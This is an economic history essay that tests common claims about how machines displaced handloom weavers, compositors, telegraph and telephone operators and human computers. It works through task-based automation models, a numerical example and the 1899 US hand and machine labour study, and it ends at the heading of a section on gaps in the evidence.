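# How machines replaced skilled clerical and craft work, and what people did next

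## The claim, the trades and the terms

Between about 1800 and 1980, machines took over most of the work of handloom weavers, typesetters, telegraph operators, telephone operators and human computers (people who did long calculations by hand for a living). Writers on technology often cite cases like these when they discuss what artificial intelligence will do to office work. They usually conclude that machines take the work people do least efficiently, one piece at a time, and that people move on to operating, designing and maintaining the machines.

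Parts of this summary appear in recent papers on different subjects. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a progression from water and steam power that relieved people of heavy labour to machines that took on increasingly complex tasks, with the early automation of information work still under human supervision. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), automation moves people from operating to supervising "rather than replacing them". *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) defines automation as machines carrying out tasks that people do not wish to perform, or cannot perform as accurately or reliably. That definition makes the pattern almost certain to hold, because a machine that took work people did well and wanted to keep would not count. The handloom weavers of east Lancashire wanted to keep their work. In April 1826, hungry and short of work, they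 spent four days smashing the power looms in local mills, according to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*.

To test the summary against evidence, it helps to split it into four claims:

1. Order. Machines first take the tasks at which people are least efficient.
2. Stages. Machines take over an occupation task by task, not all at once.
3. Roles. The human work that is left consists of operating, designing and maintaining the machines.
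4. Persons. The displaced workers themselves move into those roles.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. People most often confuse the claims about roles and persons. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2023) describes the long-standing view among historians of the American economy that, as factories replaced artisan shops, semi-skilled operatives, unskilled workers and a reduced force of mechanics took the place of craft workers. That is roughly the claim about roles, without the designers. It leaves open whether any of the operatives and mechanics had been craft workers. An earlier article by the same three economists, *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2019), says of the workers before and after the machines that "they were not the same people". Sex and age alone could separate the two groups. Men had dominated handloom weaving, but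 mill owners were more likely to put women and children on the power looms, according to the Open University account. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) reports that nearly all telephone operators were women, while the technicians who looked after the automatic equipment tended to be men.

### Five trades

Handloom weavers turned spun yarn into cloth on hand-worked looms, mostly at home. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put the number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain at 108,000 in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820. The country had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. The handloom trade lasted about three generations, from the 1770s to the late 1840s, by the dates in Bythell (2011), *The labour force*. It is a little awkward to class as skilled work, since Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans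 in one place and describe the trade as easily learned in another.

Typesetters, or compositors, picked metal letters out of a case one at a time and arranged them into lines for printing. Barnett (1926) wrote in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* that in 1887 they still worked in essentially the same way as their sixteenth-century predecessors. That year the factory produced the first few dozen Linotypes, keyboard machines that cast a whole line of type at once. By the start of 1904, about 7,500 were running in the United States and Canada, and Barnett estimated that they could do the work of 36,000 hand compositors.

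A telegraph message in Morse code needed one operator to send it and another to receive it. In 1915 the printer telegraph, which looked like a typewriter and printed each keystroke on distant machines, reached the American news agencies, which employed only a small part of the trade's operators. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) counted 1,114 Morse operators at the principal agencies that year, 1,549 in 1922 and 586 in 1931.

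Telephone operators connected callers by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began installing mechanical switching in 1919, which let callers with a dial place local calls themselves. Operators made up roughly 2% of the US female workforce in 1920 and about half of AT&T's staff.

Human computers calculated things like comet orbits and sailors' navigation tables, often in organised groups, according to the Mathematical Association of America's review of David Alan Grier's history *When Computers Were Human*. A government relief programme paid for one American project that still employed more than 300 of them in 1940, half with only paper and pencil. IBM began selling its Model 701 electronic computer in 1952, and by the 1960s machines did nearly all such work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's review of the same book.

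### Four meanings of "least efficient"

The order claim is hard to test as it stands, because "least efficient" can mean at least four things.

It can mean slowest by hand, and spinning is the obvious example. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, a spinner early in the eighteenth century needed more than 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn. Machines transformed spinning decades before the power loom made much difference to weaving. But by about 1795 the best spinning machines had cut those hours to 300, so people were also very bad at spinning compared with a machine.

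Being bad at a task can also mean being bad at it compared with a machine, and the two meanings need not agree. Suppose that one task takes a person ten hours, and a machine can do it for the equivalent of eight hours' wages. Another takes a person one hour, and a machine can do it for the equivalent of six minutes' wages. The first task takes longer by hand, but a machine saves only a fifth of its cost, against nine tenths for the second. This second meaning depends on comparative advantage, which is the ratio of what a task costs when a person does it to what it costs when a machine does it, compared across tasks. Economists use this ratio to model which tasks go to machines first. It can change without any change in the worker. In the first decade of the nineteenth century a power loom ran hardly faster than a handloom, but by the mid-1820s it had an advantage of as much as seven and a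 half to one.

People can also do a task well in small amounts but badly in large ones. An operator could connect a single telephone call in a moment, but every new subscriber added a possible connection to each existing one. An exchange with *N* subscribers therefore had *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and about 50 million for 10,000. Most of those pairs never spoke to each other, but large networks were still harder to run by hand because operators had to learn the switchboard positions and calls had to pass through several operators. Feigenbaum and Gross found that AT&T's engineers therefore recommended machines in 1917 for large cities with several exchanges and advised keeping operators in small ones, although the task was the same in both.

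Finally, the least efficient work may be the least skilled. *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society*, PSW Science's summary of a lecture on human computers, describes how the French engineer Gaspard de Prony used Adam Smith's idea of the division of labour in the 1790s to produce nineteen volumes of mathematical tables for the revolutionary government. Prony split the staff into three classes, and the lowest did little but add and subtract. The British mathematician Charles Babbage later proposed a machine to replace this class in particular, arguing that their calculations "may almost be termed mechanical", a phrase quoted by the historian of science Daston. His argument rested on how little understanding the work required, which is a separate question from how quickly the workers did it.

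In the telegraph office these meanings point to different tasks. Sending and receiving a Morse message took the same time, so slowness by hand doesn't indicate which task would be replaced first. Receiving was, if anything, more skilled, since the operator had to take down the code by ear at the sender's pace. Under the skill meaning, sending should therefore have been replaced first. But a news agency needed one sender per circuit and a receiver at every newspaper along it, so each new customer added to the receiving work. The printer telegraph eliminated the receiving operator, while sending became roughly twice as fast but still took a typist. Defenders of the order claim who don't specify a meaning in advance can always pick the one that fits the outcome.

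### Terms

A task is one distinct step of work, and an occupation is a set of tasks. A telephone operator's tasks included connecting local calls and answering requests for information. Investigators partly choose how finely to divide an occupation. Government agents who compared hand and machine production in the 1890s divided the making of one kind of men's shoe into 72 tasks by hand and 173 in a factory. The stages claim depends on this choice, because a change that looks sudden for a task can look slow for the occupation. Switching a telephone exchange to dial took a few minutes and removed only the task of connecting local calls. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) notes that the changeover took AT&T nearly a century from invention to completion.

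Mechanisation means using a powered machine for a task that a person still guides. Automation means the machine does the task without a person at each step. The printer telegraph mechanised the sending of messages and automated their receipt. Economists often use one word for both. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) defines automation as whatever enables capital to replace labour in tasks that labour used to do. That definition suits a theory of wages, but the distinction matters for the roles claim because a mechanised task needs an operator by definition, while an automated one may not.

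A routine task is one that somebody can write down as explicit rules for a machine to follow, like the additions done by Prony's lowest class. Such a task can still be hard. Connecting local calls followed fixed rules, but operators had to apply them at speed for hours, so telephone companies looked for high-school graduates with good eyesight, quick hands and an even temper.

Displacement is the loss of work in a task or occupation because a machine now does that work, whether or not anyone is dismissed. When a newspaper bought a Linotype and put one of its own compositors at the keyboard, the machine displaced hand composition, but that compositor kept a job. Barnett therefore separated the displacement of hand compositors from the displacement of printers, and found the first much larger.

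After a machine takes over part of the work, people do two kinds of task. Remaining tasks are those the machine did not take over, such as the long-distance and emergency calls that operators still handled after dial telephones arrived. New tasks are those that did not exist before the machine, such as maintaining the automatic switches or firing a mill's steam engine. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage as the main force offsetting displacement. A single job can include both kinds. According to the economist Bessen, an American weaver in 1902 looked after seven or eight power looms and made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as a handloom weaver a century earlier. The weaver still mended broken threads, as handloom weavers had, but the job now also included keeping several machines running at once, which is part of what machine tending means.

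Incumbents are the workers who hold the job when the machine arrives, and entrants are those who would have taken it up later. A switchboard operator working when her city switched to dial telephones was an incumbent. A schoolgirl who would have applied to the exchange three years later, but became a typist instead, was an entrant, though she may never have known she had lost a chance at the job.

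Which claims can be checked depends on the kind of evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of jobs at the news agencies shows that more than 900 Morse posts disappeared between 1922 and 1931, but a job count cannot show whether the people in them learned the new keyboard, changed trades or stopped working. A time study, such as the shoe factory comparison, shows which tasks a machine took over and how many hours it saved, so it can be used to examine order and stages. It cannot be used to check the persons claim, because the government published no workers' names and the original forms seem not to have survived. That claim needs life histories, which follow named people from one job to the next but usually contain little about the machines. For telephone operators, Feigenbaum and Gross combined city-level employment figures with the records of individual women. After the dial was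 introduced, employment held up among later groups of young women, but women already working as operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later.

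## Theory: which tasks go to machines first

Economists build on one of the four meanings of "least efficient", the comparison between a person and a machine. In their task model, making a product takes a set of tasks, and a firm gives each task to the person or the machine, whichever is cheaper.

In *Automation and Unemployment* (2018), Nakamura and Zeira trace the idea to a 1961 paper by the economist Champernowne. Zeira had already built it into a model of a growing economy in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). In that model, producers buy a machine only where wages are high enough to make it cheaper than workers. The same invention can therefore be worth buying in a rich country but not in a poor one, which widens the productivity gap between them. Where producers adopt it, people in the remaining tasks work with more capital, so demand for them goes up. Their wages rise,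 and the next machine becomes worth buying. If this continued indefinitely, labour's share of income would fall to zero, but the measured share has stayed fairly stable at around two thirds.

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) allows for new tasks. It places all tasks on a line from *N* − 1 to *N*, in increasing order of labour's productivity relative to capital. Machines do the tasks below a threshold and people do the rest. Atack and colleagues, summarising the model, explain that machines may not take over the next task, either because engineers have no machine for it or because the machine costs more than the worker. New tasks enter at the top of the line, where people have the greatest advantage, and an equal range of old tasks drops off the bottom.

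When the threshold moves up, people lose the tasks just below it (the displacement effect). Cheaper production also raises output, and so the demand for people in the tasks above the threshold (the productivity effect). New tasks at the top of the range also add to demand for people. In the simplest version of *The Race between Man and Machine*, with a fixed stock of capital, automation alone reduces employment and labour's share of income and may reduce wages, while new tasks have the opposite effects.

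### A worked example

For a single firm the adoption rule is short. The firm automates a task when

machine cost per unit < hourly wage × hours per unit by hand.

The machine's cost includes interest and wear, so cheap credit favours machines just as high wages do.

Suppose each unit of a product needs four tasks, A to D, and the wage is $10 an hour. Machines start out expensive and become cheaper in two steps.

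| Task | Hours by hand | Cost by hand | Machine cost, early | Machine cost, middle | Machine cost, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $50 | $60 | $20 | $10 |
| B | 2 | $20 | $15 | $5 | $2.50 |
| C | 1 | $10 | $36 | $12 | $6 |
| D | 0.5 | $5 | $120 | $40 | $20 |

At the early prices the firm automates only B, where a machine costs $15 and a person $20. A takes two and a half times as long by hand as B, but its machine costs $10 more than the worker. The firm automates A at the middle prices and C at the late ones, while people keep doing D throughout. The order depends on the ratio of hand cost to machine cost, which at the middle prices is 4 for B, 2.5 for A, 0.83 for C and 0.125 for D.

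A higher wage has the same effect as cheaper machines. At $20 an hour, the firm would automate C at the middle prices. At $3 an hour, A would cost only $15 by hand, so the firm would automate only B. As long as everyone earns the same, the wage changes how many tasks the firm automates but not their order. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) reviews models with several kinds of worker, in which pay can change the order too. If D needed a specialist at $100 an hour, its half hour would cost $50, and the firm would automate it at the middle prices, before C.

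The example also assumes that all four machines exist and that their costs fall at the same rate. If engineers had invented only the machine for A, A would go first. This makes the model hard to test, because nobody knows what a machine for a task will cost until somebody has built one. Once a task has been mechanised, it is easy to say that it must have been the one where machines had the greatest advantage. Even the government's detailed comparison of hand and machine work in the 1890s did not record labour's comparative advantage, so Atack and colleagues could not rank its tasks as the theory requires.

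A recent growth model makes an assumption closer to the popular version of the order claim. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that the tasks firms automate at any given time use, on average, at least as much labour as the average task still done by hand. They appeal to Moravec's paradox, which says that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Humans evolved to walk and see over millions of years, but did not evolve to play chess. This is a plausible reason for the assumption, but Jones and Tonetti leave the assumption for later researchers to test, so their results are not evidence for it. The assumption narrowly fails at the start of the worked example, where B takes 2 hours and the average task takes about 2.1.

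### What happens to employment

Before automation, a unit takes 8.5 hours and costs $85. Once machines do A and B at the middle prices, people work 1.5 hours on each unit, for $15, and the machines cost $25, for a total of $40 per unit.

Leave aside for now the work of tending the machines. Total employment is hours per unit times units sold, so it holds steady only if sales rise by a factor of 8.5/1.5, or about 5.7. Whether they do depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that this elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price, and that competition keeps the price equal to cost. Sales then grow by the price ratio raised to the power *e*:

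(85/40)^*e* = 8.5/1.5

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*e* = ln(5.67)/ln(2.125) = 1.735/0.754 ≈ 2.3.

A price cut of one per cent must therefore increase sales by about 2.3 per cent. If the elasticity were 1, customers would spend the same total as before, but wages would make up $15 of every $40 instead of the whole price, so employment would fall by more than 60 per cent. If the firm kept part of the saving as profit, the price would fall by less and demand would have to be even more elastic.

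The requirement is lower if someone has to tend the machine. Suppose $5 of the $25 machine cost pays for half an hour of a person's time tending it. People then work two hours on each unit, sales need to rise only 4.25-fold, and an elasticity of 1.9 is enough. The person tending the machine need not be the one who used to do A or B.

The elasticity needed to keep employment at its original level also changes over time, because the hours disappear as soon as a machine takes over a task, while the low prices that might bring some of them back arrive later. Jones and Tonetti point out that when machines improve gradually, a firm switches when the two costs are equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. In the example, the firm switches A to a machine when the machine costs $50. At that point B's machine costs $12.50 and the whole unit $77.50, hardly less than the original $85, but people already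 work only 1.5 hours on it. Keeping employment at its original level would then take an elasticity of nearly 19. As the machines get cheaper, the figure falls to 2.3 at the middle prices and about 2.0 just before C is switched.

How much later depends on how fast machines improve. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American industries the productivity of capital at the task level has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. If machine costs fell by 3% a year, the cost of A's machine would take about thirty years to fall from $50 to $20. The power loom gained on the handloom much faster than that. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. They counted automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call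 "heroic", so the exact percentage is less reliable than the general result.

All this concerns employment in making one product. Workers who lose hours there may find work elsewhere, especially if customers spend the money they save on other products.

### Fixed costs and linked tasks

The adoption rule assumes that a firm can rent a machine by the piece. Most machines also have fixed costs, which can reverse the order in which tasks are automated. Suppose each machine costs a further $3,000 a year to install and keep. At the middle prices, A's machine saves $30 a unit and covers this cost at 100 units a year, while B's saves $15 a unit and covers it at 200. A workshop making 150 units a year will automate A but not B. For small producers, the task that is slowest by hand may therefore be automated first, because it offers the largest total saving.

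Fixed costs matter for software too. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* distinguishes the cost of training a general model from the cost of customising it for a particular use. Its example is a small bakery considering computer vision to inspect its ingredients. The bakery could spread the cost of customising over only a few inspections.

The worked example also assumes that, although every unit needs all four tasks, poor work on one does not spoil the others, so the firm can decide on each task separately. Michael Kremer dropped this assumption in his 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its central formula, as restated in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), multiplies the workers' outputs together to get the firm's output. If four workers each do their part at 90% of perfect quality, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9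 × 0.9, or about 66%. If machines then do three of the parts perfectly, the result rises to 90%, and any further improvement in the last worker's part is worth about 37% more than before.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this formula to a single worker with a fixed amount of time, who can concentrate on the remaining tasks once a machine takes one over. If the worker divides an hour equally among three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the fraction of the hour spent on it, output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.037. If a machine then does one task at a quality of 0.3, slightly worse than the worker did, the worker can spend half an hour on each of the other two, and output roughly doubles to 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.075. So a machine can be worth using even if it does a task less well than the worker.

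Links between tasks can also make firms automate several at once, which counts against the stages claim. Suppose the same worker has access to better machines, with a quality of 0.6, that each cost 0.15 units of output. One machine raises output from 0.037 to 0.15, a gain of 0.113, which is less than its cost. Two machines raise output to 0.36, a gain of 0.323 for a cost of 0.30. The firm will buy both or neither. Gans and Goldfarb find that automation can jump like this even when the machines improve smoothly. They conclude that indices of exposure to automation, which add up the risk task by task, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

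Other links between tasks have similar effects. In *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster therefore adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. The larger gain comes from automating the remaining tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies work that passes through a fixed sequence of steps, some of which AI can do in an unbroken chain. It shows that a firm may do best to give AI a step at which people have the advantage, if that step sits inside such a chain. In the worked example, C costs $12 by machine and $10 by hand, but if C came between A and B, and passing the work to a person and back cost $3, the machine would be cheaper.

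There is some evidence that these mechanisms operate in practice. Demirer and colleagues found that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who scanned goods and collected payment. Cashiers who scanned faster took longer over payments, and the experiment supported the idea that people put more effort into the tasks automation leaves them. Links between tasks can also delay automation, as at AT&T, where the operators' task interacted with many others in the company.

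Jones and Tonetti use the same idea for whole industries and call it weak links. For two tasks with outputs *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, their formula for total output is

*Y* = (*Y*₁^*r* + *Y*₂^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below one, *r* is negative, and total output can never exceed the output of the scarcer task. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. If both tasks start at the same level, even an infinite amount of the first then raises total output by only about 35%. As an example, they note that computing power has become vastly more plentiful since 2000, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. Jones (2026) observes in a companion paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly,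 but a person must still decide which matrix to invert.

In the worked example, task D becomes the weak link. It accounts for $5 of the original unit cost of $85, and still $5 when the unit cost falls to $23.50 at the late prices. That makes D more important to the firm, but it raises the pay of the people who do it only if they are hard to replace. When machines take over the expert parts of a job, more people can do what is left, and wages may fall even while employment grows. Gans makes this point in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the think tank EIG, citing the economists Autor and Thompson.

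### Whether new tasks arrive, and who gets them

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation can encourage the creation of new tasks for workers. It tends to raise productivity more than wages, which makes tasks that use human labour cheaper and more profitable to introduce. But they allow that this force may not be strong enough. In their 2019 article, they attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades partly to faster displacement and a weaker flow of new tasks.

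Nakamura and Zeira are more optimistic. In their model, unemployment due to automation eventually falls to zero. Firms adopt machines only if wages are high, and wages stay high only if people have plenty of tasks to do. Continued automation therefore requires new tasks to appear faster than machines take over old ones. The argument is valid, but it assumes that automation continues and infers the new tasks from that. If the new tasks failed to appear, machines would stop displacing workers, but only because wages would be too low to justify more machines. Nakamura and Zeira also assume that labour's share of income never falls to zero, which they describe as an assumption about the future.

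The models also disagree about whether new tasks are useful. Nakamura and Zeira's model requires an elasticity of substitution above one, because otherwise producers would not adopt every new task. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, an extra task is one more possible weak link and could easily reduce output. Their model, which best explains why the remaining tasks gain value, therefore keeps the set of tasks fixed and lets people invent new procedures for old tasks, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox. The two views may be compatible if the tasks within one product depend on each other while new products add variety. Jones and Tonetti explored this extension but set it aside as too complicated.

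Who gets the new work depends largely on how firms divide tasks among people, and Atack and colleagues criticise Acemoglu and Restrepo's model for leaving this out. If one person does all four tasks in the worked example, automating A and B leaves that person with C and D. If four specialists do one task each, two of them lose their jobs. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* models how firms group tasks into jobs. Automating part of a job tends to split the job when the machine has standard interfaces, and to widen it when running the machine requires the current worker's knowledge. A displaced worker's chances of getting the new work would then depend partly on the machine's design.

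Theory is less helpful on what happens to individual people. Nakamura and Zeira assume that everyone who loses a task spends one period looking for work and has another job in the next. Their model can show how many people are between jobs at any time, but it can't test whether those people find new work, because Nakamura and Zeira assume they do.

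## Task-by-task measurement: the United States hand and machine labour study of 1899

In 1894 the United States Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to find out how machinery had changed the work of making things. The matter was urgent because the men who remembered the old methods were dying. Wright's staff spent five years on the study and published it in 1899 in two volumes of nearly 1,600 pages. They timed individual tasks across hundreds of products, so their figures provide a more direct test of the claims about order and stages than theory does.

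For each of 672 exactly specified products, 626 of them manufactured goods, the staff compared a producer who used hand methods with one who used machines. One product was fifty dozen four-inch triangular saw files. For each producer they listed every task in sequence, with the tools, the source of power, the time and the pay, and usually the worker's age, sex and occupation. They also noted which hand tasks corresponded to which machine tasks. Factories worked in much larger batches than artisans, so the staff scaled both sets of times to the same quantity.

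Atack and colleagues report that field agents had instructions to look for both the most highly developed machinery and "the most old-fashioned and primitive of hand methods." The agents found people still working by hand for about a quarter of the products. For the rest, they tracked down employers and workmen who had once made the article by hand, in one case as early as 1813.

The study's tables were so complicated, Wright wrote in 1900, that "no aggregation can be made". Historians used them only for anecdotes until the economists Atack, Margo and Rhode turned them into a dataset. *Digitizing Carroll D. Wright's "Hand and Machine Labor" Study* (2023) describes this work.

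### A hundred pairs of shoes

The men's laced shoes, for example, took 72 tasks by hand and 173 in a factory. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time and Labor Costs in Manufacturing 100 Pairs of Shoes, 1923* (1924) reprints the complete table. A single shoemaker took 1,831 hours and 40 minutes to make a hundred pairs in 1863, while 371 people in a factory took a combined 236 hours and 6 minutes in 1895. The labour cost fell from $458.19 to $59.55, almost exactly in proportion to the hours, because the shoemaker and the average factory worker both earned about 25 cents an hour in the money of their day.

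Steam drove machines in 80 of the factory's 173 tasks, including trimming, making eyelets, nailing heels and polishing. Workers still used hand tools for much of the rest. Cutters used knives and patterns to cut out the main parts of the upper, and twenty men with brushes spent 13 hours on each hundred pairs greasing, rubbing and treeing the uppers (shaping them on wooden forms).

A few tasks moved out of the shoe trade. The shoemaker carved a wooden last, the form around which he built the shoe, for each customer. This took 55 minutes a pair, or 5% of his time. The factory bought standard lasts from specialists who turned them on lathes, and used them for thousands of pairs. The 236 hours exclude the specialists' time, which would have come to very little per pair.

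The table also shows roughly how much work went into maintaining the machines. The factory's actual batch was 1,500 pairs, about a day's work for the 371 people. Only one of them was a machinist, who spent 40 minutes per hundred pairs keeping the machinery in order, or 0.3% of the total time. The engineer and the fireman who ran the main steam engine also spent 40 minutes each, and the foremen of the five largest departments spent a little over three hours between them. Nearly everyone else worked on the shoes themselves, with or without a powered machine. The table doesn't include the people who designed the machines, because Wright's staff counted only the labour of making the product and supervising the work.

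### What happened to the tasks

In their 2019 article, Atack and colleagues analysed 610 of the manufacturing pairs, which included 7,152 hand tasks and 12,473 machine tasks. The table below shows how the hand and machine tasks correspond, averaged across products. "Powered" means that steam or water drove the machine.

| Change from hand to machine | Share of hand tasks | Share of machine tasks | Share of machine time | Powered, among machine tasks |
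|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task dropped | 4% | – | – | – |
| One task stayed one task | 67% | 46% | 56% | 47% |
| One task split into several | 13% | 15% | 17% | 62% |
| Several tasks merged into one | 11% | 4% | 7% | 81% |
| Several tasks regrouped | 4% | 2% | 4% | 66% |
| New task | – | 33% | 16% | 37% |

These figures mostly support the stages claim. Two thirds of hand tasks had a single counterpart in the factory, and over half of those counterparts still used no power. Wright sought out the most modern factories he could find, and even they had mechanised only about half their tasks.

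But more than a quarter of hand tasks did not remain separate. Some machines combined them. A shoemaker used two different awls to lock the shank of a shoe in place and to attach the outsole, and a heavy sewing machine patented in 1893 did both at once. Merged tasks also saved the most time. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode 2022) used a slightly different sample to study working times and found that merged tasks took 6.5% of their former time, compared with 19% for tasks that stayed single. Ranking the shoemaker's tasks by efficiency would not have shown which ones a machine could combine.

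A third of the factory tasks were new, though many were brief and together they took only 16% of the time. Engineers and firemen accounted for about 15% of the new tasks. Another 20% or so were supervision and inspection, in which Atack and colleagues include packers and finishers as well as foremen and examiners. An artisan who made the whole article answered for its quality, but when dozens of people each did a small part, somebody had to check the result. Even with this broad definition of inspection, about two thirds of the new tasks fell into neither group.

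Atack and colleagues conclude that new tasks raised the demand for labour on balance, because they took up a share of machine time five times as large as the share of hand time that dropped tasks had taken. However, these are shares of very different totals, since machine methods cut the total time for a product about sevenfold on average. A product that took 100 hours by hand would take about 14 by machine. The dropped tasks would have taken 3 of the 100 hours, and the new tasks about 2.2 of the 14. New tasks therefore offset very little of the 86 hours saved.

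Manufacturing employment nevertheless grew enormously over the century, so output must have grown more than enough to offset the hours saved. Sales of a typical product in the study would have had to rise sevenfold to keep total hours constant. Wright's staff did not collect prices or revenues, so their figures cannot show how much of the growth in sales came from cheaper goods and how much from a larger and richer population.

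### Whether the slowest tasks changed most

The claim about the order in which tasks were mechanised is harder to test because the study records each product only before and after mechanisation. The data can show whether tasks that had been slow by hand changed more than others, but not whether shoe factories mechanised eyelets before heels.

Atack and colleagues looked at this for 4,257 tasks that had a single counterpart. In simplified form, their equation is

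ln(machine time/hand time) = product effect − 0.84 × steam − 0.28 × water − 0.36 × ln(hand time).

Steam and water equal 1 if the task gained that source of power and 0 if it did not. The product effect allows for some products having benefited more than others across all their tasks. The coefficient of −0.36 means that tasks that took longer by hand had larger proportional savings. Suppose one task took 10 minutes by hand and 2 by machine, and another task in the same product, with the same source of power, took 20 minutes by hand. The equation predicts that the second would take about 3.1 minutes by machine, a saving of 84%, compared with 80% for the first.

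This seems to support the order claim if "least efficient" means slowest by hand, but mistakes in the hand times would have the same effect. If an agent recorded 20 minutes for a task that really took 15, the task would appear both slower by hand and more improved by the machine. If machines actually saved the same proportion on every task, then, leaving the power terms aside, the coefficient would equal minus the share of the variation in recorded hand times that came from error. Errors making up 36% of the variation would therefore be enough to produce −0.36 with no real relationship. That is a lot of error, but the hand times were rough. Most of the shoemaker's 72 times are exact multiples of five minutes a pair, which suggests somebody estimated them from memory.

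The steam coefficient provides better evidence. It was −0.84 when Atack and colleagues included hand time in the equation and −1.13 when they omitted it. The difference of 0.29 arises because factories tended to use steam for tasks that had been slow by hand. Dividing it by 0.36 gives about 0.8, the average gap in ln(hand time) between steam-powered and unpowered tasks in the same product. The steam-powered tasks had therefore taken about e^0.8, or 2.2, times as long by hand as the unpowered ones. Random errors in the hand times would not create a gap like this.

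So factories did tend to mechanise the slower tasks. This does not show that people were worse at those tasks relative to machines, the comparison that matters in the task model, because the fixed cost of a machine could by itself have favoured mechanising longer tasks. Atack and colleagues included hand time in the equation partly to allow for tasks at which hand workers were especially unskilful, but they acknowledge that they could directly observe neither this lack of skill nor comparative advantage.

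What engineers could build also affected which tasks changed. For *Mechanization Takes Command?*, a member of the research team who knew the history of technology sorted the verbs in the descriptions of hand tasks into two groups, without looking at the study. The first group contained activities that someone, somewhere, could have mechanised by 1900, most often cutting, sewing, smoothing, stitching and conveying. The second contained activities with little or no prospect of being mechanised by then, most often making, putting, overseeing, finishing and marking. Within the same product, tasks in the first group were about 32 percentage points more likely to use power.

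The first group consists largely of repetitive movements and the second of work that relied on judgement, so the division resembles the one between routine and non-routine tasks. How long a task took played no part in it. The division depends on hindsight, since the expert knew which machines inventors had built by 1900, and a manufacturer in 1850 could not have drawn up the same list. Although the tasks in the first group could be mechanised, about two fifths of them still used no power in Wright's modern factories, perhaps because a machine would have cost more than it saved.

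### How much of the change came from machines

Wright expected powered machinery to explain most of the time saved. Atack and colleagues tested this in 2022 on 4,405 matched tasks and groups of tasks, 55% of which used power in the factory. On average, factory workers took 17% of the time that hand workers took. Power reduced the time for a task by about a further 65%, beyond the time saved on unpowered tasks for the same product.

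To find power's share of the total gain, they worked in logarithms, so that successive proportional savings could be added. The average gain was 1.761. Power contributed 1.037 for each task that used it, and the share of tasks that did was 0.552, so its average contribution was 1.037 × 0.552 = 0.572, about a third of the total. By the same arithmetic, the average task would have taken about 30% of its hand time even if no task had used power.

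The estimate of a third is probably too high. Owners were more likely to mechanise a task if they expected a large saving, so some of the apparent effect of power may reflect their choice of tasks. Atack and colleagues corrected for this by using the sorted verbs to isolate differences in mechanisation that came from technical feasibility rather than owners' expectations. Power's share then fell to about a quarter, although the margin of error includes a third.

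Some of the remaining gain came from dividing the work more finely. The average worker did almost half of a product's tasks under hand methods, but only 9% under machine methods. In a broader regression, measures of this division of labour accounted for about 16% of the gain, nearly half as much as power. The age of the hand records, which were on average 27 years older than the factory records, accounted for almost 10%. About a third of the gain remained unexplained. These extra figures are correlations, because Atack and colleagues could not isolate the effect of each factor.

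Factories could divide work without steam power. In *The Division of Labor and Economies of Scale*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2014) found that specialisation began as soon as a workshop grew from one worker to two. Larger establishments made goods faster, and the division of labour and powered machinery together explained all of this advantage.

The division of labour seems to have mattered even more for skill. In their article on deskilling, Atack and colleagues classified 1,703 job titles and found that skilled workers' share of working time, averaged across matched tasks, fell from 44% under hand methods to 13% under machine methods. Semi-skilled operatives took over most of the lost share. Their preferred estimate is that powered machinery caused 16% of the deskilling, while a simpler method gives 7%. In a broader regression, the division of labour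 accounted for about 46% of the deskilling and power for 8%, an effect that could not be distinguished from zero. Skilled workers' share also fell sharply in tasks that used no power.

These percentages rely on job titles to measure skill. Atack and colleagues counted a lone artisan as skilled in every task he did, however simple. The most common title in the survey was "machine hand", which they counted as semi-skilled. Yet their 2019 article quotes a 1912 description of a shoe-trimming machine whose operator had to turn each shoe quickly against a moving blade without cutting the upper. That took skill and close attention, though a much narrower range of knowledge than making a shoe. Later workplace studies examine this difference between narrow and broad skill more closely.

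If these estimates are roughly right, the common summary overstates the role of machines in both the gains and the harms. Much of the change from workshop to factory came from employers reorganising the work, which they could do with or without a new machine.

### Gaps in the evidence
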